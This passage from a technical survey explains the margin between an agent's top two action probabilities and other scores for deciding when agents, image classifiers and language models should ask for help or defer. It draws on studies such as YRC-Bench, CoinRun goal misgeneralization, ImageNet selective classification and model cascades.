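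An agent can also ignore an object that its network detects. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' agents that had learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of internal values laid out like the maze) tracked the cheese's location.

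To test whether these channels mattered, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with values from another maze. This changed the agent's most probable action at a key fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. In some mazes, they could send the agent to a spot they chose by changing just one of 32,768 values.

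Two differences may explain why the maze network represented the cheese. The cheese moved within its corner during training, so tracking it was useful, whereas the coin was always beside the wall. Mini and colleagues also looked at the middle of their network, while Trinh and colleagues looked near the end of theirs. The coin agent's network might represent the coin in an earlier layer and discard that information before the logits. If so, a detector connected to that layer could flag a misplaced coin that the margin does not reveal.

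The margin might also work better as a help signal for the maze agent than for the coin agent. Both the cheese and the corner influenced the maze agent's choices at a fork, and two competing goals could leave the top two actions close in probability. An agent with a single wrong goal has no such conflict. Mini and colleagues did not give their agent a helper, so this is a guess.

More varied training can prevent much of the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents pursued the coin much more reliably when 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to get coins anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports more robust behaviour in grid worlds from methods that choose training levels by regret, which is how far the agent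 falls short of the best possible result. Varying the coin's position is easy once someone knows that the coin will move, so a rule for asking for help is most valuable when nobody anticipated the change.

### Testing the margin in 19 environments

The moved coin is an unusually harsh test, and one game can't show how a score will do elsewhere. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, built a benchmark called YRC-Bench, short for "learning to yield and request control". It includes the margin and covers 19 environments of three kinds:

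- Three are small grid worlds from a collection called MiniGrid, in which an agent might have to find a key and unlock a door. The test grids are larger or more complex than the training ones.
- Eleven are video games from the Procgen collection. The agent trains on easy levels and is then on its own, or with an expert, in hard ones. CoinRun is one of them, but the change there is in difficulty, not in where the coin is.
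- Five are tasks for a simulated robot arm from CLIPort, such as stacking blocks in a pyramid. The test objects have new shapes and colours.

In each environment, a "novice" has mastered the training tasks but has never worked with the expert. At test time, a rule determines at every step whether the novice or the expert acts. Without the expert's help, the novices earned on average 23% of the expert's reward in the grid worlds, 32% in the video games and 45% in the robot tasks.

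Danesh and colleagues deducted a penalty for every step the expert took. The penalty was a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step, and they tried six values of α, from 1/6 to 1. For example, if an expert earns a reward of 10 in 50 steps, its average is 0.2 per step. At α = 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 per step, so an agent that always asks ends up with 5. At α = 1, it ends up with nothing. Averaged over the six values, an agent that always asks keeps about 42% of the expert's reward. By this calculation, always asking would do better than never asking in a typical video game and worse in a typical robot task.

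The study compared ten methods. Five set a threshold on a score from the novice's output: the margin, the maximum probability, the highest logit, entropy or energy. A sixth set a threshold on the output of a novelty detector. Of the other four, one always asked for help, one never asked, one asked on half the steps at random, and one asked at random at a rate chosen in advance. The study tested each method on 1,600 tasks in each environment.

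No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. If ten equally good methods won by chance, each would come first in about two, so the results give little reason to prefer any method in general. Asking at random at a chosen rate again did surprisingly well, beating more sophisticated methods, including the novelty detector, in several environments.

Danesh and colleagues also trained reference policies on the test tasks with the expert present. These are some of the comparisons:

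| Environment | How the simpler methods compared with the reference policies |
|---|---|
| DoorKey (find a key, unlock a door) | The highest logit matched them |
| LavaGap (cross a room without touching lava) | The margin and one version of the novelty detector came closest |
| Climber (climb to the top of a level) | Scores from the novice's output were statistically level with them |
| Packing boxes in pairs | The best of the simpler methods scored 0.73 and the worst reference policy 0.83 |
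| Stacking a pyramid | The reference policies were at least 40% ahead |

Danesh and colleagues single out the margin in only one of 19 environments, LavaGap. They suggest that the lava separates the novice's confident moves across open floor from its uncertain ones near the edge. A small margin should be useful here, since the agent is uncertain where a mistake would be fatal. But the five output scores are closely related, so a narrow lead in one environment is weak evidence that the margin is better than the others.

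### Where a single score falls short

A method in this benchmark can fail because its threshold is badly set or because its score is a poor guide. To separate these causes, Danesh and colleagues first took the best method in each environment and set its threshold with full knowledge of the test results. This made little difference in most environments, though it helped noticeably in CoinRun and in a combat game called Bossfight. They then replaced the score and threshold with a neural network trained on the test tasks, which improved performance substantially in 10 of the 19 environments.

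In about half the environments, the main obstacle was that the rule only compared the margin with a threshold. Such a rule treats all situations with the same margin alike, whereas a trained network can learn, for example, that a small margin matters near an enemy but not on open ground.

In the box-packing task, the reference policy that scored 0.83 received only the novice's action probabilities as input, yet it beat every threshold on a score calculated from them. The probabilities evidently contained useful information that the margin, the entropy and the maximum probability didn't capture. The comparison isn't quite even, because the reference policy had practised with the expert and could learn when the expert's help is useful.

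In 15 of the 19 environments, the reference policies did better when their input included the raw observation than when they had only the novice's features or probabilities. The advantage was large in the video games and robot tasks and negligible in the grid worlds, where the novice's features already described the simple layouts well. This fits the coin experiment, because training a policy only to act does not reward it for keeping information that is useful only for recognising its mistakes.

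### Disagreement between value estimates

An agent can gauge its uncertainty by comparing several estimates instead of relying on one output. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a simulated driver whose network has several "heads". Each head predicts the possible future rewards of an action and trains on a different part of the driver's past experience. Their predictions tend to differ where experience is scarce and converge as the driver gathers more. The method uses the average distance between these predictions to decide when to ask an expert.

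It also calculates a second kind of uncertainty, the spread of bad outcomes that the heads jointly predict for the driver's next action. A familiar junction with unpredictable traffic would score high on this spread and low on disagreement between the heads. The margin between the top two action probabilities cannot distinguish these two kinds of uncertainty.

A learning agent can also use disagreement to decide when it no longer needs to repeat a question. In *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sahir and Das (2022) had agents for Atari games build a model of their teacher from the advice they had received. In one version, the agent asked only when it and its model of the teacher were both uncertain. Using both uncertainties improved learning in several games, but not reliably in all. *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement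 Learning* (2023) uses a similar model and reuses old advice when the variance of the model's predictions is low, since low variance suggests that the teacher has already dealt with a similar situation.

An action can be a poor choice even when the agent's estimates of its value have low variance, however. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about an agent that stores advice from a language model and must decide whether to follow it again. The agent's estimates might all agree that the stored action is worth 40 and another is worth 100. A rule based on variance alone wouldn't flag the stored action, so the agent also needs an estimate of how much worse that action could be than the best one.

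According to the same work, an answer gives the agent information, and can change its estimates, if it depends on facts the agent doesn't have. The agent learns nothing new if the adviser merely suggests an action that the agent can already evaluate as well as anyone. By this standard, the expert in the coin experiment was very informative, because its choice of action depended on a coin that the agent's policy largely ignored.

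Disagreement among agents would probably not have revealed the misplaced coin. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour in agents trained from several different random starting points. A group of such agents would mostly agree on running past the coin, because they all learned from levels in which going right was enough.

A conflict between a policy and its own value estimate might have been a signal to ask for help, but it would have come too late. Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent walked through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to go right, while the value estimate had learned to favour the wall, so the two conflicted only once the agent had passed both the coin and the wall.

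### Detecting what is new

In principle, a novelty detector suits the coin experiment well, because no training level had a coin in the middle. Trinh and colleagues used one called Deep SVDD, which trains a neural network to map familiar observations into the smallest possible sphere. It then scores a new observation by its distance from the sphere's centre.

With the screen as input, the detector did only slightly better than the five scores from the action distribution. A coin takes up few pixels, and the background and monsters vary much more from level to level. With the agent's features as input, the detector did better, about as well as asking at random. But it triggered requests for help throughout the level, and Trinh and colleagues found no connection between those requests and the coin. It may have succeeded for the same reason that random asking did.

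In YRC-Bench, this detector and scores from the novice's output tied in 16 of 19 environments. The detector did better in two and the output scores did better in one. Danesh and colleagues recommend starting with the output scores because they need far less computation. They make an exception for cases where a scene's appearance is a poor guide to what the task requires.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to want a good detector of unfamiliar situations. It studies agents, such as an AI surgeon, that can make irreparable mistakes. Such an agent can't learn to avoid fatal actions by trying them, so it asks a mentor when its situation is unlike anything in its experience. Under standard assumptions, the agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually stops needing help.

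It is hard to define which environments count as similar. Measured by pixels, a level with a coin in the middle is almost identical to a level without one, although the right action may be completely different. A detector that flagged every difference of that size would also flag irrelevant changes, such as new wallpaper. A useful detector has to flag the differences that change what the agent should do, but an agent that has learned the wrong goal is unlikely to identify those differences reliably.

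A third approach is to estimate risk directly. As Trinh and colleagues describe it, a method by Xie and colleagues (2022) has an agent ask for help when it predicts it may be about to do something it can't undo. This accounts for the stakes, which the margin doesn't, but the agent has to learn to make this prediction during training. Trinh and colleagues wanted a rule they could add to an agent someone else had already trained.

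### What simulated experts can and cannot show

The experts in these experiments were other programs, which makes it possible to run thousands of tasks, repeat each one exactly and give every method the same help. A person could hardly be available to choose an action at any step of 1,600 tasks in each of 19 environments. Simulated experts are therefore well suited to showing that an agent asks for help at worse moments under one rule than under another, or than it would by chance.

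Tests with simulated experts are weaker evidence of how much an agent will gain from asking people. In the coin experiment and most of YRC-Bench, the experts had trained on the kind of level that was new to the agent. In an environment that is new to everyone, the helper may know little more than the agent. Danesh and colleagues also acknowledge that their experts lack the variability and biases of people, and that a real helper's time may be more valuable at some moments than at others.

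People may also misjudge when an agent needs help. duo-ai's *Skyline*, part of the documentation for a software package for this kind of problem, points out that an agent may not perceive the world as a person does, so a situation that looks easy to one may be hard for the other. A person watching the coin agent run smoothly through a level might not step in until it had passed the coin. This is one reason YRC-Bench uses trained reference policies instead of people to estimate the best possible result.

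Results also depend on how asking is penalized. YRC-Bench deducts the same amount for every step the expert takes, whether the steps come together or far apart. duo-ai's *Problem setting* adds a second penalty each time control passes between the agent and the expert. Suppose both penalties are 1 and an episode lasts 100 steps. An agent that asks for ten steps in one block in the middle switches control twice, for a total penalty of 12. An agent that asks at random on 10% of steps switches control about 18 times, for a total of about 28. Random asking did well in experiments that did not penalize interruptions, but it might look considerably worse if the expert were a person.

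## Comparisons with other scores on classifiers

Scores are hard to compare on agents because each action changes what the agent sees next. Two robots that ask for help at different moments soon end up in different rooms, which makes it hard to tell which had the better score. Classifiers avoid this problem because researchers have thousands of images with known labels, and can rank the same predictions by every score and repeat the comparison on dozens of models. But mislabeling one photograph doesn't make the next one harder, whereas a robot that takes the wrong door may end up somewhere its directions don't describe. Classifier tests therefore measure how well a score picks out mistakes, but not how much an answer helps an agent finish its task.

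### The risk–coverage curve

A classifier that can defer accepts only the predictions whose confidence score is above a threshold. Its coverage is the share of cases it accepts, which for an agent is the share of decisions it makes without asking for help. Its risk is the error rate among the accepted cases. The risk–coverage curve shows the risk at each level of coverage.

Here are ten invented predictions, sorted from the largest margin to the smallest. Each row shows the result of accepting that prediction and all those above it:

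| Margin | Prediction | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.94 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.85 | Right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.77 | Right | 50% | 0% |
| 0.70 | Wrong | 60% | 17% |
| 0.58 | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.41 | Right | 80% | 12.5% |
| 0.22 | Wrong | 90% | 22% |
| 0.08 | Right | 100% | 20% |

With a threshold of 0.3, the classifier accepts eight predictions and gets one wrong. With a threshold of 0.1, it defers only the last case, which it had predicted correctly, so its error rate is slightly higher than if it had deferred nothing.

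The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the error rates in the last column, here 0.0857. Lower is better. A perfect score would put both mistakes at the bottom, giving an area of 0.0311, and a random order would average 0.2, the overall error rate. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) points out that a more accurate classifier gets a lower AURC even if its score ranks mistakes no better. Cattelan and Silva therefore rescale the area so that a perfect ranking gets 0 and a random one gets 1. In the example, the normalised AURC is (0.0857 − 0.0311)/(0.2 − 0.0311) = 0.32.

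If the curves of two scores cross, the better score depends on how often the classifier can defer, which a single number doesn't show.

### Results from 84 image classifiers

Cattelan and Silva compared scores on 84 ready-made classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used 5,000 images to tune the scores and 45,000 to test them. One kind of tuning divides the logits by a temperature, which they chose to minimise the AURC. The other normalises each image's logits separately.

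These are the normalised AURCs for two of the classifiers. An earlier survey had found that EfficientNet-V2-XL's confidence scores were unusually bad at separating its mistakes from its correct predictions. VGG16 is less accurate, but its maximum probability was already a good confidence score.

| Score | EfficientNet, untuned | EfficientNet, normalised | VGG16, untuned | VGG16, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
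| Margin | 0.382 | 0.173 | 0.190 | 0.189 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.173 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Maximum probability | 0.440 | 0.173 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Entropy | 0.597 | 0.172 | 0.197 | 0.184 |
| Highest logit | 0.768 | 0.169 | 0.338 | 0.202 |

Without tuning, the margin was better than the maximum probability on EfficientNet but slightly worse on VGG16. The logit margin was far better on EfficientNet but clearly worse on VGG16. Normalising the logits removed nearly all the differences on EfficientNet.

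When EfficientNet used its untuned maximum probability to decide which images to reject, its error rate on the accepted images never fell below 5%, however many it rejected. At low coverage, rejecting more images raised the error rate. With the tuned score, the classifier could reach an error rate of 2% while accepting 55% of the images.

Across all 84 classifiers, these are the average improvements in normalised AURC over the untuned maximum probability:

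| Score | Untuned | Best temperature | Normalised logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.020 | 0.056 | 0.066 |
| Logit margin | 0.055 | Does not apply | 0.062 |
| Maximum probability | 0 | 0.058 | 0.068 |
| Entropy | 0 | 0.059 | 0.068 |
| Highest logit | 0 | Does not apply | 0.069 |

The averages ignore losses. If a score did worse than the maximum probability on some classifier, or gained less than 0.01, Cattelan and Silva counted its gain as zero, since anyone who checked could go back to the maximum probability. The averages for the untuned margin and logit margin therefore overstate the benefit to someone who has no labelled cases to check with.

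When labelled cases are available for tuning, the choice of score matters less than the goal of the tuning, and hardly matters at all. Choosing the temperature that gives the best calibration improved the maximum probability score by only 0.037, compared with 0.058 for the temperature that gives the best ranking. Normalising the logits and taking the highest one needed fewer than 500 labelled images to come close to its best performance on ImageNet. Tuning helped 58 of the 84 classifiers considerably. On the other 26, nothing Cattelan and Silva tried was noticeably better than the plain maximum probability.

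### Why normalising the logits helps

To normalise an image's logits, Cattelan and Silva subtract the average logit μ from each one and divide by a measure of their overall size, the p-norm. The score is the highest result:

score = (z₁ − μ) / (|z₁ − μ|ᵖ + |z₂ − μ|ᵖ + … + |zₙ − μ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here z₁ is the highest logit and n is the number of categories. A value of p around 5 or 6 worked well on average.

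They had expected this to correct overconfidence, but the classifiers it repaired turned out to be underconfident. A network can be underconfident because it gives too much total probability to hundreds of unlikely categories, even though each gets very little. In a related network, EfficientNet-B3, the categories ranked 100th and below together had twice as much influence on the maximum probability as the runner-up. After normalisation, their combined influence on the score was about 2% of the runner-up's.

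An invented example with 1,000 categories shows the effect:

| | Clear winner | Close rival |
|---|---|---|
| Top two logits | 8 and 4 | 8 and 7 |
| The other 998 logits | 0.5 each | −3 each |
| Maximum probability | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Margin | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Logit margin | 4 | 1 |
| Normalised highest logit (p = 5) | 0.996 | 0.908 |

The maximum probability ranks the image with the clear winner as more doubtful, only because its 998 unlikely candidates together take about 35% of the probability. The margin puts the images in the right order, but those candidates still shrink it. They don't affect the logit margin. They barely affect the normalised score either, because subtracting the average leaves their logits near zero, and the fifth power of a number near zero is negligible.

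Cattelan and Silva suspect that the problem comes from training methods that discourage certainty, such as label smoothing, which trains a network to give every wrong label a little probability, but they don't settle the cause. A robot with 37 available actions has far fewer very unlikely options than a classifier with 1,000 categories, so this repair would probably improve its margin less.

### The scale of the logits and distribution shift

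Rescaling the logits can change how softmax scores rank cases, as it changed the order of the margins in the passage and the hall. Liang and colleagues point out that no particular scale is the natural one, so anyone could make a softmax score look better or worse without changing a single prediction. (Tuning the temperature for a lower AURC makes deliberate use of this.)

They recommend the logit margin, which avoids this problem, and a variant that first divides each logit by the length of its weight vector in the network's last layer. The two performed similarly in most of their tests.

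For ImageNet, they tested a classifier called EVA on a mixture of ordinary photographs, corrupted ones and photographs of things outside its 1,000 categories, on which every prediction is wrong. Two other tests used wildlife photographs from familiar and new locations, and product reviews by familiar and new customers. The table gives the average height of the risk–coverage curve in per cent, first over coverages up to 10% and then over the whole curve:

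| Score | ImageNet | Wildlife | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 0.34 / 5.43 | 1.84 / 10.0 | 1.83 / 14.2 |
| Maximum probability | 5.21 / 6.56 | 1.38 / 10.1 | 1.88 / 14.0 |
| Entropy | 7.04 / 7.61 | 1.34 / 10.6 | 1.89 / 13.8 |
| Energy | 14.1 / 11.8 | 36.1 / 34.4 | 1.98 / 14.4 |
| Distance to familiar examples | 1.24 / 7.16 | 8.16 / 10.7 | 16.1 / 20.1 |

The logit margin clearly outperformed the maximum probability on ImageNet, especially among the most confident predictions, but the two were about level on wildlife and reviews. Even the ImageNet result is little evidence about distribution shift, because the logit margin was already far ahead on ordinary photographs alone. There, the figures for the most confident tenth were 0.16 for the logit margin and 3.20 for the maximum probability (lower is better). EVA may simply have been one of the classifiers whose softmax scores needed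 correcting. The wildlife and review tasks also had fewer categories, 178 and 5, and so fewer implausible candidates. Liang and colleagues did not test the margin between probabilities, so these results support it only indirectly.

Cattelan and Silva found that tuning a confidence score on ordinary images still helped on corrupted ones. One classifier's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 58.9% at the second of five levels of corruption. To get back to 80.8% on the images it accepted, it had to reject 48% of all images using the maximum probability, but 41% using normalised logits. An agent that asked for help instead of rejecting images would need to ask fewer questions for the same accuracy.

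A score that is good at detecting mistakes can be poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and vice versa. Using the benchmark in their software package *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) found that a single ordinary network was highly competitive with more elaborate methods at rejecting its mistakes on ImageNet, but that ensembles of several networks clearly beat it at detecting images of unfamiliar kinds. The second result fits the coin experiment, where an agent's action probabilities gave little warning that anything had changed.

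These comparisons don't show which score will suit a new model. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) compares the margin, the maximum probability and entropy on fixed image classifiers, and studies how many labels it takes to certify that one score's error rate is within a chosen tolerance of the best. The same approach could work for an agent, given a record of its decisions and the right answers.

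### Choosing what to label

The margin has its best record in active learning. In *Is margin all you need?*, Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared it with many other methods on 69 tabular datasets. In the medium-sized setting, a network started with 100 labelled cases, then received 50 more labels and was retrained in each round. After three rounds, choosing the cases with the smallest margins gave higher accuracy than choosing at random on all 38 datasets where the difference was statistically significant. The average gain was 1% to 3%.

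The margin also beat BALD, which measures disagreement between randomised copies of the network, in all 37 significant comparisons. The margin's lead over the maximum probability and entropy was slight. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), the margin and the maximum probability both finished at 63.4% accuracy, against 61.9% for random choice. A method that spreads its small-margin choices over groups of similar examples reached 64.3%.

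In late 2026, Hofman and colleagues again found that no method beat an ordinary network with margin sampling on two tabular datasets. On small photographs, ensembles did better, mostly because they were better classifiers already. They matched the ordinary network with margin sampling even when the images to label were chosen at random. However, *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) warns that margin sampling can be less efficient than labelling randomly chosen examples when the data have many features and few labels.

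In active learning, the network trains on each label, so one label can improve many later predictions, whether or not the network's own guess was right. When an agent asks for help, the answer corrects only one decision, and only if the agent would have got it wrong. So even if the margin is a good way to choose which examples to label, it may not be a good way to decide when to ask.

Suppose a network gives a case's two likely labels probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the case resembles 200 others that the network gets right 55% of the time. If labelling the case raises that accuracy to 60%, it prevents ten mistakes. A second case has probabilities of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 and is unlike any other, so labelling it may not improve the network's predictions on other cases. A program choosing what to label should pick the first case, which has the smaller margin. But an agent that will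 not learn from the answer should ask about the second, because the answer prevents 0.60 mistakes on average, compared with 0.45 for the first.

Hofman and colleagues suspect that cases with inherently unpredictable labels tend to lie near category boundaries, and that labels there are useful for training. For an agent, this unpredictability can be a reason not to ask, since the helper may have to guess too. The results from active learning are more relevant to an agent that trains on the answers it gets, as one of Chi and colleagues' robots did.

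### Models trained to defer

Developers can train a classifier to defer instead of setting a threshold on a score. The usual version adds "hand this to a person" as an extra label, and its training loss weighs a penalty for deferring against a penalty for mistakes.

*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned deferral methods with thresholds on five uncertainty scores. The task was to detect glaucoma in 101,442 retinal photographs, about 3% of which showed it. One score was 1 − 2|s − 0.5|, where s is the probability of glaucoma, which equals one minus the margin. With only two labels, the margin ranks images in the same order as the maximum probability, so the study can't show which of the two is better.

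Wundram and Baumgartner averaged each method's accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, counting only the images it did not defer. This average rose as the margin threshold deferred more images to a person. With the two trained methods, it rose at first but began to fall once one deferred more than about 15% of the images and the other more than about 40%. One of the two methods had learned to defer mostly images that showed glaucoma, whether or not it would have classified them correctly. The trained methods were also hard to adjust, because each new deferral rate required retraining with a different cost parameter, and a slight change in that parameter could alter the rate drastically.

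Most uncertainty scores were bunched near zero, and a small change in the threshold sometimes made a classifier defer everything. The margin stopped working properly when Wundram and Baumgartner added moderate noise to the images. Only two scores still worked properly, both computed by running the network repeatedly with slightly different weights. On real photographs from a camera absent from the training data, every classifier did too badly for a test of deferral to be meaningful.

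That study covered one disease and two trained methods, but Liang and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for training. They tested a network with a built-in selector that had learned which predictions to reject. The selector performed as well as the logit margin on a set of small photographs, but worse than both the logit margin and the maximum probability on ImageNet.

Training helped in about half of YRC-Bench's environments, but those networks were trained on the test tasks themselves, which isn't possible for a classifier that has only the original data.

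### Mistakes that matter more than others

An overall error rate counts every mistake equally. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, studied a case where that is clearly wrong. Their network sorted retinal photographs of people with diabetes into four grades of disease, two of which require treatment. They ran it 30 times on each image with randomly varied weights and deferred 20% of the images. These are the shares of the remaining serious cases that the network wrongly placed in a safe grade:

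| Score used to choose which images to defer | Serious cases missed |
|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 44% |
| Entropy | 40% |
| Disagreement between runs, all grades | 34% |
| Disagreement between runs, serious grades only | 30% |

Toure and Stephens did not test the margin, but it has the same weakness as the maximum probability and entropy. It does not distinguish a tie between two safe grades from a tie between a safe grade and a dangerous one.

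Deferring can also help some groups of people much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets on which classifiers tend to learn shortcuts. One task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly drain the fluid with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have not yet been treated.

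On all five datasets, overall accuracy rose as the classifier deferred more cases. In a task on sentence pairs, deferring half of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest accuracy, and from 77% to 95% for the group with the next lowest. In a task on recognising hair colour in photographs, accuracy fell for the lowest-accuracy group, because the classifier was more confident when it was wrong about that group than when it was right. On four of the datasets, a threshold on the margin would have deferred the same cases, because there were only two labels.

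These are confident mistakes, like running past the coin. Jones and colleagues found that deferring improved accuracy for every group when they had trained the classifiers to be about equally accurate across groups before any deferral, although this method requires knowing the groups during training. They found that changing the threshold did not solve the problem.

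## Language models and the robots they drive

A game agent or an image classifier chooses from a fixed list, but a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the two most probable tokens may not stand for different actions.

### What counts as an action

A developer can treat single tokens, lettered options or whole commands as the actions, and this choice can change whether the agent asks for help. Suppose a household robot's language model names the next step in words and gives these (invented) probabilities to whole commands:

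| Command | Probability |
|---|---|
| Go into the bedroom | 0.36 |
| Enter the bedroom | 0.34 |
| Go into the kitchen | 0.20 |
| All others together | 0.10 |

The margin is 0.02, so a robot with ε = 0.1 asks for help. But the top two commands both mean going to the bedroom, and their combined probability is 0.70, which gives the bedroom a margin of 0.50 over the kitchen. Splitting an action's probability between two wordings can also make the robot choose the wrong action. If the three probabilities were 0.30, 0.28 and 0.35, the robot would go to the kitchen, although the bedroom had a total of 0.58. Holtzman and colleagues named this problem "surface form competition" in a 2021 paper that *Language Model Cascades* (2024) cites.

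Lettered options avoid the problem by giving each action a single token. The prompt lists the bedroom as A and the kitchen as B, and the model replies with one letter. In *Reinforcement Inference*, Sun (2026) read a model's answers to ten-option exam questions this way. However, someone has to write the list, and a model may favour certain labels whatever they stand for. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) rotated the labels in some of their experiments for this reason. They also counted a measurement as valid only if the permitted labels had at least half of the total probability.

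Software agents often write tool calls, which are commands to another program. Suppose two possible calls, each 12 tokens long, differ only in whether the direction is "left" or "right". The margin is 0.04 at the direction token and 0.99 at each of the other 11, including the first. The average margin is 0.91. With ε = 0.1, the agent asks for help if it uses the lowest margin, but not if it uses the first token's margin or the average. However, the lowest margin can also come from a token that doesn't matter, such as a choice between two spellings. Scoring by the least certain token also made calibration worse in Zollo and Zemel's robots.

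Another option is to multiply the token probabilities to get the probability of the whole call. This penalises long actions. Ten tokens at 0.95 each give 0.60, while a single one gives 0.95. Taking the geometric mean removes the penalty, but the scores of the possible actions then no longer add to one.

### Access to token probabilities

Matsnev wrote in June 2026 that most commercial services do not expose token probabilities. However, *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) used token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and Sun got the 20 most probable tokens at each position from DeepSeek's service in early 2026. When You and colleagues tested 46 models from nine developers, they read probabilities where they could and otherwise recorded only which option the model chose.

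Developers who run an open-weight model themselves can see every logit. If they use a service that returns probabilities for only the top 20 tokens, they can still compute the margin, but not the exact entropy over the whole vocabulary, which also depends on the thousands of tokens the service leaves out.

### Handing a query to a larger model

Large models cost more to run, so a developer may want a small model to answer the easy queries and defer the rest. Ramírez, Birch and Titov (2024), in *Optimising Calls to Large Language Models with Uncertainty-Based Two-Tier Selection*, used the margin to decide which queries to defer. The small model answers first, and if the margin at the first token of its answer is too small, the large model answers instead. They compared this with methods that train an extra network to decide which model should answer, using three pairs of models on nine tasks.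 The margin gave the better balance of cost and performance in 25 of the 27 combinations. The outputs were short, which suits the method because the first token usually determines a one-word answer.

*UCCI* (2026) extends the idea to longer outputs by averaging the margin over all the tokens. It then uses past cases to convert this average into a probability of error, and chooses the threshold with the lowest cost. The conversion assumes that the probability of error never falls as the average margin shrinks, so it can't correct the order if the margin ranks outputs poorly by their risk of error.

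Averaging the margin over all tokens could rank records poorly when some are long. Suppose one doubtful value has a margin of 0.1 and every other token has a margin of 1. The average is 0.955 in a 20-token record and 0.9955 in a 200-token record. The longer record looks less doubtful because its average is ten times closer to 1, although both records are wrong if that one value is wrong.

The helper can also be the same model, reasoning for longer. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (2025) compares the margin with three other scores for deciding when a model should discard its quick answer and reason step by step. Sun used entropy and maximum probability for a similar purpose. DeepSeek-v3.2 answered 12,032 exam questions, and whenever its entropy was above 0.8 or its maximum probability was below 0.6, Sun returned its first answer with an instruction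 to solve the problem afresh.

| Questions that got a second attempt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| The doubtful 61% | 84.0% |
| All | 84.4% |

Retrying a random 61% of the questions would have captured about 61% of the possible gain, raising accuracy to only about 75%. Using the two scores to choose which questions to retry captured nearly all of the gain, so the scores were very good at identifying where more thought would help. Sun acknowledges that an initial trial guided the choice of thresholds, which may make the result look better than it is. But accuracy stayed between 83.7% and 84.3% across 16 pairs of thresholds, while the share of questions retried ranged from 53% to 76%.

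### The margin after written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing before it answers can give its final token a high probability even when it could easily have reached another answer. Suppose a robot is looking for a wallet behind one of two doors, and 55% of the arguments its model might write favour the left door and 45% the right. Once the model has written "so the wallet must be on the left", it gives "left" a probability of 0.99. The margin at the final token is about 0.98 whichever door the argument favours. Sampling 20 arguments and counting their conclusions would give about 11 votes to 9, a margin of 0.10.

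Early evidence suggested that the final margin was more useful than this. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave models questions without telling them to reason. They took the ten most probable first tokens, let the model continue from each, and averaged the margin over the tokens of each final answer. One question was about the total price of 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The model's default answer was $60, with an average margin of 0.029. A continuation that worked through the calculation reached the correct answer, $64, with a margin of 0.994.

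They then picked the continuation with the largest margin for each question. These are the results for PaLM-2 Large on 100 school mathematics problems and on whether celebrities were born in odd or even years:

| How the answer was chosen | Mathematics | Birth years |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at every step | 44% | 57% |
| Most probable of ten continuations | 37% | 55% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 51% | 57% |
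| Largest margin over the answer tokens | 72% | 95% |

Wang and Zhou mention that the maximum probability over the same answer tokens did only slightly worse than the margin, so most of the improvement seems to have come from scoring the answer instead of the whole text, and little from subtracting the runner-up's probability. On the mathematics problems, 88% of the continuations with the largest margin contained written reasoning. The margin largely separated answers with reasoning from guesses, which is less useful now that many models reason by default.

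The margin may separate right answers from wrong ones much less well when all the answers follow written reasoning. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues that the answer tokens mostly restate a conclusion the model has already reached, so they can have high probabilities even when the reasoning is poor. It proposes scoring only the reasoning. However, *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined a method that discards reasoning with low token confidence and found that, on the examples it studied, much of what the method detected was the length of the reasoning.

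*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses Wang and Zhou's margin as a training signal. A model trained this way may produce large margins more often, so a threshold chosen before training would need rechecking.

### Margins in language-driven robots

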